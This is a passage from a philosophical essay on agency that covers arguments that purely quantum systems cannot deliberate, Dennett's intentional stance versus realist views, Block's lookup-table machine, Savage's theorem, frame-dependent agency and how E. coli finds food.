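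Researchers study the problem mainly because observed behaviour is a poor guide to what a system will do next. According to *Behavior versus structure*, a system that behaves like an agent in the cases we have observed may not do so in others, whereas one with the structure of an agent will. The maintenance robot with fixed rules, for example, could pass for a planner until somebody moved the engineer's office. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming competence at every goal up to a certain depth, but an observer who has seen the robot achieve only a few goals cannot know that it meets that assumption.

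## Whether a purely quantum system could be an agent

The theorems about world models derive structure from competence. Adlam and colleagues instead assume the structure, requiring an agent to be able to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They argue that a purely quantum system, one that follows the basic laws of quantum mechanics with no measurements and no disruption from its surroundings, cannot meet all three conditions. For most of the argument they assume that the environment is purely quantum too.

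They allow that different fields may need different concepts of agency. They chose a demanding one because it describes how people deliberate, which is what quantum theories of mind and free will try to explain. So even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether a purely quantum system could be an agent in a looser sense.

### Superpositions and copying

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in state |0⟩, state |1⟩, or a superposition of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so nobody can work out a and b from a single qubit.

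A superposition differs from a bit whose value is unknown. Physicists can apply an operation to either |0⟩ or |1⟩ after which a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they apply the same operation to the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the measurement always gives 0. If the superposition were really a bit that was already either 0 or 1, the measurement would give 1 half the time.

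The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis, which for a qubit is a pair of states that a suitable measurement can always tell apart. A qubit has many other bases, such as the pair (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so whether a state counts as a superposition depends on the basis one uses.

The no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published in 1982, states that no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state. The proof is short:

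1. Suppose a machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit. It turns |0⟩ and the blank into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩ and the blank into |1⟩|1⟩.
2. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that it acts on each part of a superposition separately and adds the results. Given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the machine therefore produces a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.
3. Two real copies would be in the state (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.
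4. These states are the same only if a or b is zero, in which case there was no superposition to copy.

If a and b are equal, the machine's two qubits always give the same result when measured, whereas two real copies would give different results half the time.

The theorem allows a state to be copied if it belongs to a known basis. As *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) points out, anyone can copy the outcome of a measurement, but not the superposition that existed before it. We can copy everyday information because of decoherence. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which drives them towards states in one preferred basis, roughly that of definite positions. Purely quantum systems, as Adlam and colleagues define them, have no preferred basis. Their argument therefore allows for agents in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where the quantum state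 never collapses but decoherence still supplies a basis.

The linearity of quantum mechanics is an empirical discovery. So even if we could know the three conditions by reflection alone, the conclusion that purely quantum systems cannot meet them would not be a priori.

### Where an agent has to copy

Adlam and colleagues argue that an agent copies information at two stages, first when it builds a model of its environment. A purely quantum agent cannot copy unknown states. It could swap a state from the environment into its memory, but its model would then describe a state the environment no longer has.

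The agent then copies the model to try out each action on it. To decide between walking to campus and taking the bus, for example, it has to model each option both in the rain and in the dry. Each scenario starts from the same information about the present. Adlam and colleagues leave probabilities out of their main argument, which makes the quantum agent's task easier because it then needs only one copy per action.

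We rarely notice this copying because it takes no effort with ordinary memory. Someone who remembers California's population can use it to estimate the state's energy consumption, and then again to estimate how many bananas Californians eat. If the figure were an unknown quantum state, the first calculation would use it up.

Adlam and colleagues argue that applying both actions to a single copy in superposition would not help the agent, because the result would not show which outcome came from which action. The agent would need to know that already, and then it would have no reason to run the model.

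### Choosing the better action when copies are free

Suppose the environment contains an unlimited supply of qubits, all in the same unknown state. The agent can now model each action on a separate qubit, but Adlam and colleagues argue that it still cannot meet the third condition.

In the paper's example, the agent's goal is to put a qubit into the state |0⟩. It can leave the qubit alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries both actions on separate qubits, leaving one alone and flipping the other. A further operation then applies the successful action to a third qubit. If all the qubits start in |1⟩, the flipped trial succeeds, so the agent flips the third qubit and reaches its goal. It also reaches its goal if they all start in |0⟩.

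Superpositions cause the problem. Because the operation is linear, its effects on |0⟩ and |1⟩ constrain what it does to every combination of them. Suppose each qubit starts in the state √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩. Leaving the third qubit alone would give a 0.75 chance of finding it in |0⟩, and flipping it would give 0.25, so the agent should leave it alone. The circuit does this instead:

| Trial left alone | Trial flipped | Probability | Action on third qubit | Chance of 0 |
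|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9/16 | Leave alone | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Flip | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 3/16 | Equal blend of both | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/16 | Equal blend of both | 0.50 |

The overall chance of success is 0.625, lower than if the agent had not deliberated and had left every qubit alone. Adlam and colleagues prove that no rule for breaking ties between trials would make the circuit pick the better action for every starting state.

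### Is perfect choice too much to ask?

The proof rules out a circuit that always picks the better action, but not one that nearly always does. With unlimited copies, the agent could leave 21 qubits alone as trials and count how many are in |0⟩. A circuit with blank qubits can do this count reversibly, without measurement. The agent then leaves the last qubit alone if most of the trials are in |0⟩, and flips it otherwise. For the state in the table, it leaves the qubit alone with probability about 0.994 and succeeds with probability 0.747, close to the maximum of 0.75. If the two actions were almost equally good, the agent would need more trials to tell them apart, but a mistake would also matter less.

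This seems reliable by any ordinary standard, and the third condition appears to require only reliability. But Adlam and colleagues hold that a circuit fails the condition if it gets close to the target without choosing the single best option. They could reply that a person who makes a mistake still does one thing, whereas the circuit ends in a superposition of having left the qubit alone and having flipped it. This would add a new condition that a choice must have a single outcome. That condition might also exclude the agents they accept in the many-worlds interpretation, who make different choices in different worlds if their decisions depend on a quantum event.

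Linearity does not seem to be an obstacle when copies are plentiful. Adlam and colleagues admit that an environment with so many copies is unrealistic, and the no-cloning theorem prevents an agent from making its own, so the argument is stronger when copies are scarce.

### How good approximate copies are

An agent with one qubit in an unknown state can still make imperfect copies. Physicists measure their quality by fidelity, the probability that a copy would pass a test for being in the original state. A state chosen at random has an average fidelity of 1/2. The best machine that works equally well for all states produces two copies with a fidelity of 5/6, or about 0.83. The copies get worse as the agent considers more actions, because it needs more of them. For M copies the best fidelity is (2M + 1)/(3M), which is 0.70 for ten copies and approaches 2/3 as the number grows.

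Adlam and colleagues tested four circuits on 26 evenly spread starting states. The circuits reached the target with an average fidelity between 0.66 and 0.69. These averages were almost the same whether the circuits received perfect copies or made approximate ones, because the approximate copies are correlated in a way that makes up for their lower quality. One circuit tried only flipping, and did as well on average as the one that compared flipping with not flipping.

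The circuit that compares the two actions averages 0.67, which Adlam and colleagues regard as only slightly better than the 0.5 one would get by taking a random state from the environment. But an agent with only these two actions would average only about 0.74 on these states even if it always chose correctly, because sometimes neither action works well. The circuit therefore achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over chance. Adlam and colleagues also think that better circuits may exist.

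The case against quantum agents is weaker if we use the four requirements instead of the paper's three conditions, because the four require an agent to represent its environment and the consequences of its actions, but not to do so accurately. Nobody has a perfect model of the weather, and a poor copy of a state could still represent it. A system that chose between actions using poor copies might still be an agent, though a poor one.

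### Considering one option at a time

A quantum agent could try to consider its options one at a time, as people usually do, by simulating one action, undoing the simulation to recover the model, and then simulating the next. Adlam and colleagues reply that undoing the simulation also erases its result.

The agent could record the result in a separate qubit before undoing the simulation. This works if the model is in |0⟩ or |1⟩. But if the model is in an equal superposition, recording the result entangles the two qubits, so neither has a definite state of its own. After the agent undoes the simulation, the model is no longer in its original superposition and behaves as if it were in either |0⟩ or |1⟩, with equal probability. Any simulation of the next action would then start from the wrong state.

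Running the simulations in turn therefore avoids the need for several copies at once, but the agent still cannot extract information from an unknown state without disturbing it. The method works approximately when the result of each simulation is nearly certain, because recording such a result barely disturbs the model.

Adlam and colleagues accept that an ordinary agent would have the same difficulty with unknown quantum states. They also accept that a fully quantum agent can meet all three conditions if its environment contains only states from a basis it knows, though they call this the classical limit. The obstacle is therefore the agent's ignorance of the basis, not what the agent is made of.

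### Simple agents on a quantum computer

Quantum agents are much easier to build under looser concepts of agency. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, use Russell and Norvig's definition, under which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. They ran several such agents on an IBM quantum computer.

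The simplest agent records whether a qubit is 0 or 1 and switches another qubit on or off accordingly. A second agent records a qubit's value, then guesses what it will find when it checks the qubit again after a known rotation. The best guess is the first value, which is right 75% of the time in theory and was right 71.5% of the time on the machine. The most elaborate agent bets on the second result being 1. It stakes 1/4 if the first result was 0 and 3/4 if it was 1, the smallest stakes the rules allow. This should break even on average, whereas always staking 3/4 should lose 0.25 per game. When Laux and Cavalcanti scored the bets by the results in the agents' memories, the two strategies averaged −0.03 and −0.27 per game.

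In about half the runs, the experimenters reversed everything the agent had done before making their final measurements. The statistics violated a limit that would hold if every observation had a single, absolute outcome and no choice of experiment affected anything outside its future. The violation was 0.306 for the betting agent, where the limit is zero and quantum theory allows at most 0.828. They conclude that the experiment has loopholes, for instance because all the qubits were on one chip, but the result is good evidence that the agent's record was still in a superposition.

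Adlam and colleagues say that a purely quantum system cannot deliberate or act using a record that consists only of its entanglement with the thing it observes. Laux and Cavalcanti were not replying to them, but their betting agent does use such a record to set its stake, even though the qubit it observes is not in a state from the agent's basis. The agent doesn't deliberate, however, because Laux and Cavalcanti worked out the right stakes in advance, and the circuit places them without calculating probabilities or comparing options. Like a thermostat, it therefore fails the requirements to rank goals and to represent the consequences of actions.

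Thompson, Riechers and colleagues use a similar concept of agency in *Energetic Advantages for Quantum Agents in Online Execution of Complex Strategies*. They treat an agent as something that carries out a strategy by responding to each input in light of earlier ones, and prove that quantum agents can do this while giving off less heat than any classical agent. Their result does not cover how an agent might choose its strategy.

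### Responses to the argument

Some physicists had already defended the possibility of quantum agents. *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020) describes agents with quantum memories, for which observing the world is not clearly distinct from acting on it. It suggests that ignoring such agents could be a mistake like the one early computer scientists made when they overlooked quantum computing. Adlam and colleagues reply that this work addresses how such agents might sense things, but not how they would make decisions.

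Others see the no-cloning theorem as an obstacle too. Perrier and Bennett's *Quantum AGI* (2025) lists it among the results that complicate building a general AI in quantum settings. *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) claims that a purely quantum subject could have no stable or retrievable records of the past. That claim seems too strong, since Laux and Cavalcanti's agents retrieve earlier results and act on them, although an outsider can erase those results by reversing the circuit.

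There does not yet seem to be a published rebuttal of Adlam and colleagues. *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?* (Ghose, 2026) accepts their argument and extends it to evolution. Evolution needs records that organisms can inherit, a way to copy them with occasional errors, and irreversible loss of the alternatives. Ghose argues that copying is well defined only relative to a preferred basis, so evolution could not start without one. If so, a purely quantum world would not evolve even the simple organisms that some biologists count as agents. But this argument is about whether agents could evolve, and someone might still build a purely quantum agent.

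### Whether quantum parts would be redundant

Adlam and colleagues direct their argument mainly at quantum theories of mind, such as that of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose, who attribute consciousness to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If the brain's quantum states belong to a basis that the brain "knows", it can copy them, but then ordinary computation would do the same job and the quantum processes seem redundant. If the brain doesn't know the basis, it can't copy the states in order to deliberate. A defender could say that consciousness is quantum and deliberation is classical, but would then have to explain how information gets from one to the other.

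The claim about redundancy is open to doubt. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues, 2026) constructs environments that take in ordinary actions and return ordinary observations and rewards, but that no classical model with a finite memory, however large, can reproduce. Along some possible sequences of events, every such model either stops distinguishing good actions from bad ones or recommends a worse action at least half the time. A quantum model whose memory is a single qutrit, a quantum system with three basis states, reproduces these environments exactly.

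An agent could therefore benefit from a quantum memory even if everything it observes and does is classical. But it could not copy an unknown state of the qutrit to compare two actions, so it would need a classical record of past events from which to prepare a fresh qutrit for each action. This need for a record supports Adlam and colleagues' view that a deliberating agent needs classical resources, while the benefit of the memory shows that the quantum part of a hybrid agent need not be redundant. But the environments are artificial, and Lumbreras and colleagues do not show that brains contain such a memory or face problems that require one.

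## Whether agency lies in behaviour or in internal structure

The betting agent that Laux and Cavalcanti ran on a quantum computer places the stakes a sensible gambler would place, although no part of it compares one stake with another. This may not matter to instrumentalists, who judge agency by patterns of behaviour, but realists judge it by internal states and so would not count the system as an agent, however well it bets.

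### The intentional stance

The best-known defence of the instrumentalist view comes from Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, who compares three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's composition and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent:

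1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose.
3. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Suppose we hear a woman on the phone telling her husband to pick up some wine, because he is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour. We can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. To predict this from physics, we would have to calculate a vast number of interactions, including the car's braking at each junction.

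Dennett holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires. He sees no further question about whether it truly has them or only seems to.

Dennett does not count everything as a believer, because he requires the intentional stance to give us predictions we did not already have. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett points out that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

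### How each side reads the four requirements

Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness, which depends only on behaviour, from goal-directedness, which depends on real internal representations. Each of the four requirements has a behavioural version and a representational version.

| An agent | Instrumentalist reading | Realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| represents goals | Ascribing a goal helps us predict what it does. | An internal state stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. |
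| ranks and selects among them | Its choices fit a fairly stable order. | Some mechanism compares its goals or determines which one prevails. |
| represents its environment | It acts as we would expect if it knew the relevant facts. | Internal states carry information about its surroundings and can be wrong. |
| represents the consequences of its actions | It chooses as if it had foreseen the results. | It has information about what its options would lead to, and uses this to choose. |

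On the instrumentalist readings, the four capacities go together, because we ascribe beliefs and desires jointly to explain a whole pattern of behaviour. Instrumentalists therefore don't have to add coherence as a separate requirement, as Shea thinks realists do. On the realist readings, a system could have any one of the four capacities without the others.

Dennett allows for internal representations. He thinks that once the intentional stance works for something, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and that a state could count as one only because of its role in regulating behaviour. He also considers whether the brain contains a language of thought, with internal states structured much like the sentences we use to report beliefs. He finds some version of this plausible, because a finite brain that can learn almost without limit must have an efficient way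 of storing information. But he regards it as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be false. If he is right, we cannot know by reflection alone that agents have this kind of internal structure.

### A thermostat and a chess program

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. But he grants it only about half a dozen beliefs, with very little content. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to other equipment, so nothing about it concerns heat in particular. Suppose we gave it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it would suit fewer other jobs, and we would have more reason to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks the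 difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous but one of degree, with no point at which real representation begins.

A realist can deny that a simple thermostat is an agent. It is unclear whether its set point represents a goal by Ward's criterion, but the thermostat fails the fourth requirement either way because it does not represent the consequences of its options.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a test that could exclude the thermostat without requiring it to have representations. Talk of goals is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and we would not expect to find anything in its physiology common to exactly those cases. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every opening and closing of the switch, so saying that the thermostat wants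 a warm room unifies nothing further. Ward's criterion is similar but applies to internal states, whereas this test applies only to our explanations.

A chess program does better on both views. Dennett says that it won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. The intentional stance therefore lets us narrow down the program's next move considerably, even when we can't predict the exact move. A conventional program also has much of the structure that realists require. It stores the current position, works out the positions that could follow, scores them, and chooses the move that leads to the best score.

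The two sides may still disagree about what the program wants. Suppose it tends to control the centre of the board, although its scoring rule counts only pieces. An instrumentalist can say that it wants to control the centre, because assuming so helps us predict its moves. A realist will probably say that it wants to be ahead in pieces, and that controlling the centre is a side effect.

### Block's machine

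The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep these replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

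1. Someone types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

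Block extends the argument to a robot, though he does not discuss agency. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, its programmers could list a response to every possible sequence of inputs. The robot would find food, avoid danger and change its plans just as a person would. An instrumentalist who looks only at behaviour has to count it as an agent that meets all four requirements. A realist can deny this, because the robot only looks up its next movement and never compares the results of different options.

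Block supports his conclusion with an example from chess. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking of him as a genius. The example has a weakness, because Jones's behaviour could also expose him if he played a single opponent and had nobody to copy. The behaviour of Block's machine would not expose it, at least within the hour.

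Nobody could build the machine, but Block argues that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He seems right, because the size of the list, like that of the robot's lookup table, is only a practical obstacle.

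Block reports that Dennett raised a version of this objection in 1978, as the respondent to an earlier draft. Dennett proposed that sensible responses amount to intelligence only if the system produces them in a way that averts the explosion in the number of possibilities. Block points out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it ambiguous. If postponing the explosion is enough, a machine with a large memory might meet the condition during a short conversation. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not meet it, since our brains may only postpone the explosion. Still, Dennett's condition is much weaker than the realist readings of the four requirements, because it excludes huge tables without specifying what an agent must have instead.

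*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on different grounds. It holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so we need not look at its internal processes. One might point out, for instance, that the machine could not discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished the list. Block's reply to this example is that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either.

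### What Savage's theorem proves

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Instrumentalists might hope the theorem supports their view, since it seems to derive beliefs and desires in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the theorem with the example of a walk. States are ways the world might be that the person cannot control, such as rain or no rain. Outcomes are what the person cares about, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Going out without an umbrella, for example, gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Savage's axioms concern preferences between acts. Roughly, they require the following:

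- The preferences are complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the person prefers.
- How good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs.
- If the person would rather bet on one event than another, this does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- If the person prefers one act to another, changing the outcome of either act in a sufficiently unlikely event does not reverse the preference.

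Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique except for its zero and unit, such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of f is

U(f) = sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

We can infer how probable someone thinks an event is from the bets they prefer. If they would rather stake a prize on rain than on heads in one toss of a fair coin, they must think rain has a probability above 1/2. If they would also rather stake it on getting at least one head in two tosses than on rain, they must think the probability of rain is below 3/4, and further bets narrow the range.

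Savage's theorem requires far more information than an observer could get by watching a person's behaviour. The person must have preferences about every possible act, where an act is any way of assigning outcomes to states. Some of these acts are nonsensical, such as one that nobody could choose because it gives a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain. Richens and colleagues, whose method recovers a model from an agent's policy, also point out that a policy specifies only the most preferred action, whereas Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all of them.

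### Why the theorem does not reveal what goes on inside

Even if we had a complete record of someone's preferences, the theorem would establish only that we can represent that person as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

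They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and thinks a certain plan would endanger her, but he goes on doing what will keep her safe. Savage's theorem would still assign him the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow. The objection that nobody could have such a divided mind would need a further claim about how minds work, which the theorem does not establish.

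Different beliefs and desires can also produce the same choices. Suppose the theorem gives someone a probability of 0.5 for rain. This result depends on the axiom that an outcome is equally good in every state. Without that axiom, we could say that the person gives rain a probability of 0.25, but values everything twice as much when it rains and two thirds as much when it doesn't. Since 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5, the person would choose the same acts.

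The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that the best explanation of such orderly preferences may still be that the person has roughly the beliefs and desires the theorem provides. This is reasonable for people, since we have other evidence of their beliefs and desires, but less convincing for systems in general. According to *Math for AI safety*, competition may favour agents that we can model well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. Competition would then explain why the description fits, and nothing inside the systems would need to calculate expected utility.

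### Goals and beliefs for any behaviour

If we may ascribe any goals and beliefs we like, we don't need Savage's axioms to describe behaviour as maximising expected utility. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at every junction to decide whether to turn left or right. We can ascribe to it any beliefs about where the roads lead and a utility function that is zero for every outcome. Every action then has an expected utility of zero, so the robot maximises expected utility whatever it does. Savage excludes this case by requiring that the person is not indifferent between all acts.

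McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, model a system by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They ascribe to it an environment it believes it is in and an event it wants to bring about. They prove that any system that never acts at random can be given an ascription that makes its behaviour the only optimal one. For example, we can suppose the system believes that doing anything except what it actually does would make success impossible.

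A random policy can also be optimal for some goal, but other policies will then be equally good. If tossing a coin at each junction is optimal, both turnings must be equally good whenever the robot tosses it, so it would do just as well by always turning left. This can fail if the system has limited abilities, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) explain in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. In a simple case, an absent-minded driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always takes the exit, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin each time, he has a 1 in 4 chance of success, the best a driver without a memory can do.

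McGregor and colleagues prove that if we can interpret a system as optimal for some goal, we can still do so after each observation and action, if we update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. The only peculiarity is that the system must update as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose it wants to succeed once and can't tell whether its first step worked, though it probably did. Its next step matters only if the first one failed, so it should act on that assumption. Apparent learning from evidence can therefore also be part of an observer's description, and doesn't by itself show that a system is a real agent.

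We cannot identify agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, because any system's behaviour is. This does not refute Dennett, because he requires the description to be useful for prediction. Suppose we ascribe to a system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would be fatal. We could not use that belief to predict what the system will do, because we would already have to know its behaviour to ascribe the belief. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which ascriptions are more natural or useful, and call this a crucial missing component.

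One compromise is to check whether the beliefs and goals ascribed to a system fit its internal workings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts with a physical system and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden. The test is whether the system's internal states could stand for beliefs about those facts and change as such beliefs should, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This excludes some interpretations that fit the system's behaviour but not its internal states. But McGregor and colleagues call the conditions for interpreting internal states as consistent beliefs relatively weak, and note that a system that meets them has more than one such interpretation.

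### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a choice of reference frame. They adapt the account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, and divide it into four properties. For each property, the frame has to settle something that they think the facts about the system leave open. Their main example is a thermostat, which we can assess in two frames:

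| Property | What the frame has to settle | A frame in which the thermostat qualifies | A frame in which it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it is distinct from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | Around the sensor, dial and switch | Around the whole house, so that the thermostat is only a part of something |
| Source of action: its actions originate in it | Which causes to include | Only the sensor, switch and room temperature | Also the owner who sets the dial and the engineer who wired the switch |
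| Normativity: it has a goal | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | Ascribing the goal helps us predict what it does | It must have several different ways to reach the goal |
| Adaptivity: it adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of the goal | Which changes count as adapting | Any change of output in response to the temperature | Only a change in the rule it follows |

Abel and colleagues give other examples for each property. The boundary around a person with a stick could include or exclude the stick. A causal model of a system may contain an agent under one choice of variables but not under another. We can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C has the goal of doing so, or even that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. We need some further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness, to dismiss such goals as meaningless.

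They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and have not yet given a precise definition of a frame or a formal proof. They infer that agency depends on the frame because each of the four properties does, but this does not follow for every system. A rock might lack one property in some frames and a different one in others, and so never be an agent. A person might have all four in every reasonable frame. But one system that is an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another is enough to support the general claim, and the thermostat is a plausible example.

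Abel and colleagues say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is more doubtful. Whether a whale is a fish depends on how we define "fish", but biologists have good reasons to classify animals by descent. There might also be good reasons to prefer some frames for agency, for instance because they help us predict what systems will do. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame.

### Is agency like velocity?

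Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be real, as velocity does. A train passenger can be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and the passenger's velocity is a matter of fact once we have chosen a frame. Similarly, once we have settled what counts as a boundary, a cause, a goal and an adaptation, it is a matter of fact whether the thermostat is an agent.

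But the analogy is imperfect. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, and at everyday speeds all frames agree about how fast two cars are approaching each other. Abel and colleagues give no such conversion for agency and identify nothing on which all frames agree. If one person says a thermostat adapts because its output changes, and another denies it because its rule stays the same, they may agree completely about the thermostat and just use "adapt" differently. In this respect agency seems more like being tall, which is relative to a comparison class. Someone can be tall for a jockey, but there is no theory of how to convert this into being tall for a basketball player.

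*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a regress problem. If an agent has a boundary only because another agent draws it, that other agent needs a third to draw its boundary, and so on. This is a good objection to the view that observers create agents by choosing a frame, but not to frame-dependence itself, because a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the train whether or not anyone chooses the train as a frame.

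Frame-dependence makes it harder to argue that something must meet the four requirements to be an agent. The realist readings of the requirements amount to choosing a demanding frame. Someone who prefers a less demanding one can accept every fact about the thermostat and still call it an agent, so a defender of the thesis has to show that the demanding frame is better.

### The hardest question for each side

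Realists have to explain which internal states count. They can't require all agents to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose psychology differs in many ways, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He says only that his own machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, and admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. Other realists give more definite answers, but they disagree. On Butlin's account, the human replica that forms by chance in a swamp is not yet an agent, but by Ward's criterion, if its brain works like ours, it represents goals from the start. Until realists settle such cases, it will often be unclear whether a system meets their version of the requirements.

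Instrumentalists have to explain why a useful description is more than a convenience. An engineer who understands a thermostat does not need to ascribe beliefs to it. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics might not need to ascribe any to us either. It would be strange if we were agents only to observers who lacked that knowledge.

Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. They would still not see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but it is an objective fact that the stance succeeds.

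This answers the charge of convenience well, but it does not show that beliefs and goals inside the stockbroker produce the pattern. Block's robot could place the same order in as many ways. To exclude the robot, a realist needs a reason why it matters how the robot produces its behaviour. An instrumentalist who counts the robot as an agent has to accept that a system can meet all four requirements with only a list and a way to search it.

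## Organisms and practices that seem to lack the structure

Nobody will ever build Block's robot, so a realist loses little by denying that it is an agent. Bacteria are harder to dismiss, because they exist and find food without any sign of planning. People also do many things with no apparent goal, such as whistling while they work.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long, swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It cannot steer towards food, but it gets there anyway:

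1. When the motors that drive the filaments all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell in a roughly straight line for about a second.
2. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction.
3. Receptors on the cell's surface bind certain sugars and amino acids. The more they bind, the less the cell activates a protein that makes the motors reverse, so it tumbles less often.
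4. Over the next few seconds, enzymes adjust the receptors until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again, even if the concentration of food stays high. The receptors therefore respond to changes in the concentration, not to its level.

As a result, the cell swims for longer when it happens to be heading towards food. Suppose it covers 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back. It drifts towards the food at nearly 4 micrometres a second, or about two body lengths a second.

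The bacterium comes closest to meeting the requirement to represent its environment. The adjustment of its receptors carries information about the concentration a few seconds ago. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they cannot use as food, which could be called a mistake, but only if the receptors' state stands for food and not just for the chemical. The philosopher Tyler Burge would deny that it represents either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* quotes a passage in which he grants that human vision and an amoeba's sensitivity to light lie on a physiological continuum, but holds that perceptual representation is a distinctive kind of psychological state.

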